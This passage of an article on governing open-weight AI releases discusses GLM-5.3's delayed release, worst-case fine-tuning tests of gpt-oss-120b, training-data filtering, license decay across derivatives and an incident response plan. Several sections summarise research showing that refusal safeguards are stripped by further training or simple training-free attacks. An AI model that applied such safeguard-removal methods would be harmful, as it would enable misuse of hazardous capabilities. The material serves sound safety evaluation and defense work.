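Z.ai had also released much of the model before the delay began. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, which was already available for download in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). All the improvement came from further training, which raised the model's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 24.4 to 54.4. Canceling the release would have kept the results of that training from the public, but a well-equipped team could have tried to reproduce them starting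 from GLM-5.2.

#### What the two weeks could achieve

Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what Z.ai achieved with the delay. The company said it had added safeguards that reject malicious requests. These probably helped on its own service, but by early October people were offering versions of the downloaded model without safeguards.

Repairs to other people's software should last longer. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Once a project fixes a flaw and its users install the update, attackers can't exploit that flaw on those machines, however many copies of the model exist. Two weeks is a short time to fix thousands of flaws, though. The number fixed by August 28 would be a better measure of how useful the delay was than the number found.

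The model's size also keeps some people from running it. Cornelißen calculated that a Mac with 512 gigabytes of memory, costing a little over €10,000, could just about load a moderately compressed version. He argued that an attacker who could afford such hardware could also have paid $20 for access to a hosted model, so the release helped attackers less than the headlines suggested. But he pointed out that no provider can block someone who runs the model at home, which is an advantage for an attacker whose accounts keep getting banned.

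### Gated download

Gated download protects the developer less than a staged service does because everyone approved receives the file and can pass it on, as happened with LLaMA a week after its release.

The risk of a leak rises quickly with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the file. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients and over 99% with 1,000. A gate may therefore keep a model private among a few testers for a while, but it is unlikely to do so among thousands of researchers.

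Z.ai did not restrict who could download GLM-5.3. However, its license requires organizations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a security review before they offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Companies that large are easy to identify and have reason to respect a license. The condition may also have a commercial purpose, since these companies could compete with Z.ai in selling access to the model.

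### Testing the most dangerous version

A developer planning to publish weights needs to know what others could modify them to do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but who couldn't train a similar model from scratch. They trained private versions that no longer refused dangerous requests and gave some of them extra training in each subject.

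OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

| Comparison | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI's hosted model o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the others; similar on average in outside tests | No better on any test |
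| With other open-weight models | Generally the most capable; about 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 in outside tests | Not compared |
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on some tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Little or no gain |

OpenAI had already judged o3 below the High level, and its safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss-120b was also below that level. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

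This is much better evidence than a test of whether the released model refuses bad requests, because an attacker can remove the refusals. It may still underestimate the danger, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used fairly simple tools, and did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out earlier. The comparison with other open-weight models may have made the released model look more dangerous than it should, since those models did not get the same extra training.

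The results also become outdated, even though the weights of gpt-oss-120b stay the same, because people may find better ways to train the model or connect it to better tools. Meanwhile, more capable open models have come out, so an attacker has less reason to use this one. A developer should repeat the tests when methods improve. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but the developer could still warn model hubs and users.

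Comparing each model only with its competitors can also hide how risk builds up over many releases. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test, a score of 80 would be dangerous, and each new release scores three points more than the last. Every release looks like a small step, but the tenth reaches 80. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well as the increase.

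### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Testing can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it does not make the model safer. One way to make a model safer is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss-120b's training data for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. When neither model refused to answer, gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way.

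A more thorough filter worked much better in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). (A different O'Brien wrote *Deployment corrections*.) The researchers trained several language models from scratch, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

The filter first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats and kept any document with fewer than two. In the two-stage version, a small language model then selected which of the remaining documents to remove. This used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

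The researchers tested the models on biology questions that stand in for knowledge of how to make weapons. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

#### How long the filtering held

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, but the protection still held after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, so someone who adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

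O'Brien and colleagues themselves call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount". The training took about 17 hours on two data-center processors, which would cost around $100, assuming each costs $3 an hour. Good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. But if somebody published such a collection, other people could use it without paying to make their own.

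A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a user gives it. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the questions. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both trained the model further and supplied the information. Supplying the information may not help an attacker much, since someone who can find the right passage can also read it.

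The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, so the experiment does not show how well filtering would work on a model like GLM-5.3. The experiment also dealt with factual knowledge found in a small part of the training data, and filtering seems less effective against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Filtering would probably also be difficult to use against hacking, because much of what a model needs for hacking is ordinary programming skill.

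### Safeguards added after training

Most developers add safeguards after the main training, when the model has already learned the information they are meant to withhold. By 2024, researchers had proposed ways to make these safeguards hard to remove. One group reported that its model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Another reported that its safeguards withstood up to 5,000 steps of further training.

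In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on both models and found that small changes to the setup could make either safeguard fail. In one case, they used the original researchers' model, code and data and changed only the order of the examples. Such a safeguard might still deter a careless user, but a developer could not rely on it to stop a determined one.

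Qi and colleagues recommend making narrower claims about safeguards, as the makers of safes do. One common rating means a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly state which changes to the model its safeguards withstood and how much training the testers used. Hubs and customers could then tell what nobody had tested.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested safeguards designed to resist further training. Well-known attacks that require no training raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. When deciding whether to publish a model, a developer should therefore assume that somebody will remove its safeguards.

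### Green, yellow and red zones

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI published a framework for turning test results into a decision about release. Tse and colleagues recommend considering what a modified model could do, who might misuse it, where people would use it, and how well society could cope with the harm. The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Meaning | Decision |
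|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages, restrict downloads or offer only a hosted service |
| Red | The risk is unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

A model can be rated green only if the risk from versions without safeguards is also acceptable, so a developer can't move it from yellow to green just by training it to refuse more requests. The developer would have to learn that the model is less dangerous than feared, remove the dangerous ability in a way that lasts, or wait until defenders are better prepared.

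The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of a well-managed release but doesn't say which zone it was in when Z.ai published the weights. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's favorable account of its own decision. Under the standard for the green zone, the safeguards Z.ai added in August should have counted for little. The case for release would have to rest on what the security partners learned and how many flaws defenders had fixed.

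#### Who would respond to a red model

A developer might put a model in the green zone and later discover that it belongs in the red one. Tse and colleagues say that efforts must then shift to "ecosystem-level responses". This is correct, but it leaves open who should do what. They look to hubs and deployers and mention shared warning systems and emergency plans, but they do not set out an order of steps or name a coordinator.

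Suppose that Z.ai reclassified GLM-5.3 as red tomorrow. At least six groups would have something to do.

| Who | What they could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Close its page and service, explain the danger, publish hashes and warn known users | It loses sales and has to admit a mistake |
| Model hubs | Remove the model and its derivatives, and block identical uploads | They may disagree about the danger, and they miss altered copies |
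| Publishers of converted versions | Delete their copies and post the warning | They may be anonymous or no longer active |
| Cloud and hosting companies | Stop offering the model to customers | They may not know what customers run on rented machines |
| Governments | Order known companies to stop using or distributing it | They need a legal power and have little reach abroad |
| Defenders | Fix software flaws or, for a biological danger, screen orders for DNA | The work takes time and money |

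The first four groups can make the model harder to get, and governments can make those groups act faster. Only defenders can reduce the harm from private copies without finding the copies, so a developer should contact defenders and the hubs at the same time.

The statement is right about who still has power to act, but it is not a plan. If each group waits for another to confirm the danger, people will keep making copies. A developer could reduce this delay by asking the main hubs before release what evidence they would need to restrict a model within hours. It could make a similar arrangement with the few groups that publish the most popular conversions.

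### How far restrictions travel

Many developers also try to prevent misuse through the license, for example by banning military uses or surveillance. The license can require anyone who publishes a derivative to include the same rules, but each publisher has to copy them over, because fine-tuning or compressing the weights does not do this automatically.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often restrictions on harmful uses persist in derivative models. They collected data on 2.14 million Hugging Face models in October 2025 and found about a million links between parent models and their derivatives. They then followed 1,916 models with these restrictions through up to ten generations of derivatives.

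Visible evidence of the restrictions halved about every 1.31 steps. The fitted curve is roughly:

*share still showing a restriction = 0.5^(number of steps ÷ 1.31)*

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 7% after five. A fine-tuned version of the original is one step away, and a compressed copy of that version is two.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether public information was enough to tell which kind of terms applied to a derivative. It was enough for 38% of models one step from the original and 9% of those seven steps away. The share did not fall steadily in between, and at some steps it was above half. Many model pages had no usable license information, and other models had parents whose terms were unclear.

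A restriction missing from a derivative's page may still be legally binding. The study measured whether people could see restrictions, not whether a court would enforce them, and it covered only one hub at one time. But visibility often matters more to someone handling an incident, because a user who has never seen a rule is unlikely to follow it. Safety warnings on the original page will probably be lost in much the same way, since people making derivatives have to copy those too.

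The study also simulated what would happen if hubs filled in missing licenses. Copying the terms from a parent model barely helped unless the hub did it for nearly every model, because many models had no ancestor with clear terms. Requiring uploaders to declare a license worked better. When the rule covered 75% of the models that lacked clear terms, outsiders could follow the terms for about 20 steps on average before the terms became unclear for most models, compared with seven today. The results varied widely between simulations, and a declared license can be wrong, but a hub could introduce the rule without examining any weights.

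### A response plan for a small team

A team of three or four people can prepare for most incidents in a day or two. It should write the plan before release and keep a copy outside the hub account, in case an attacker takes it over.

| What to prepare | What to write down or do | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to withdraw | Name two people who can each close the page or service without waiting for a meeting | Until one of them leaves |
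| Contacts | List the safety and legal addresses of the main hubs, the publishers of popular conversions and a security response team | Check every few months |
| File hashes | Save the hash of every published file and every private test version | Permanently, but only for exact copies |
| Recipients | List testers, approved users and companies known to use the model, with permission to email them | Until people pass the file on; it is still useful for warnings |
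| Account names | Register the team's name and obvious variations on the main hubs, and keep old accounts | As long as the team keeps the accounts |
| Reissue channel | Set up a mailing list and a permanent page for corrected versions | As long as people read it |

The two people with authority need to agree in advance on when either can act alone. A credible report of malicious code or illegal images should be enough to close the page at once, but a complaint about poor answers can wait for a discussion. If the team has put an identifying mark in the weights, it should store the detection method with the hashes.

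The team should post the reissue page on its own website as well as on a hub. The page should give the hash of the corrected version so users can tell it from an imitation. The original download page should invite users to join a mailing list, because people are more likely to sign up when they first download a model than after something has gone wrong.

When an incident happens, the order of work could be:

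1. **In the first hour,** save the evidence and the current download figures, then close or restrict whatever the team controls. If the files may contain illegal images, contact a child-protection organization before copying anything.
2. **On the first day,** post a notice with the reason, the affected versions and their hashes. Write to the hubs, the publishers of conversions and everyone on the recipient list, and find out which legal deadlines apply.
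3. **In the first week,** search for renamed and altered copies, follow up with hosts that have not replied, and say when to expect a corrected version.
4. **After a month,** search again, because people may have uploaded new copies after the first removals.

The team should rehearse the first two steps with a harmless test model. A rehearsal can reveal that only one person has the password, or that removing the weights also removes a small file that other people's software needs.

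#### Measuring success

The team also needs to decide in advance what would count as success. It can measure how long it took to close the official page, how many known recipients confirmed deleting or replacing the file, and how long a person unfamiliar with the incident needs to find a working copy. These are better measures than whether any copies are left, which the team could never confirm because it can't count private copies. For a defective model, the team can also compare downloads of the corrected version with downloads of the remaining old copies.

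Counting removed copies can be misleading. Suppose the team finds 40 public copies and gets 30 removed. That is 75% of the copies, but if the other ten accounted for 60% of the downloads, the removed ones accounted for only 40%. The team should therefore record the downloads of each copy at the start and contact the hosts of the most popular ones first.
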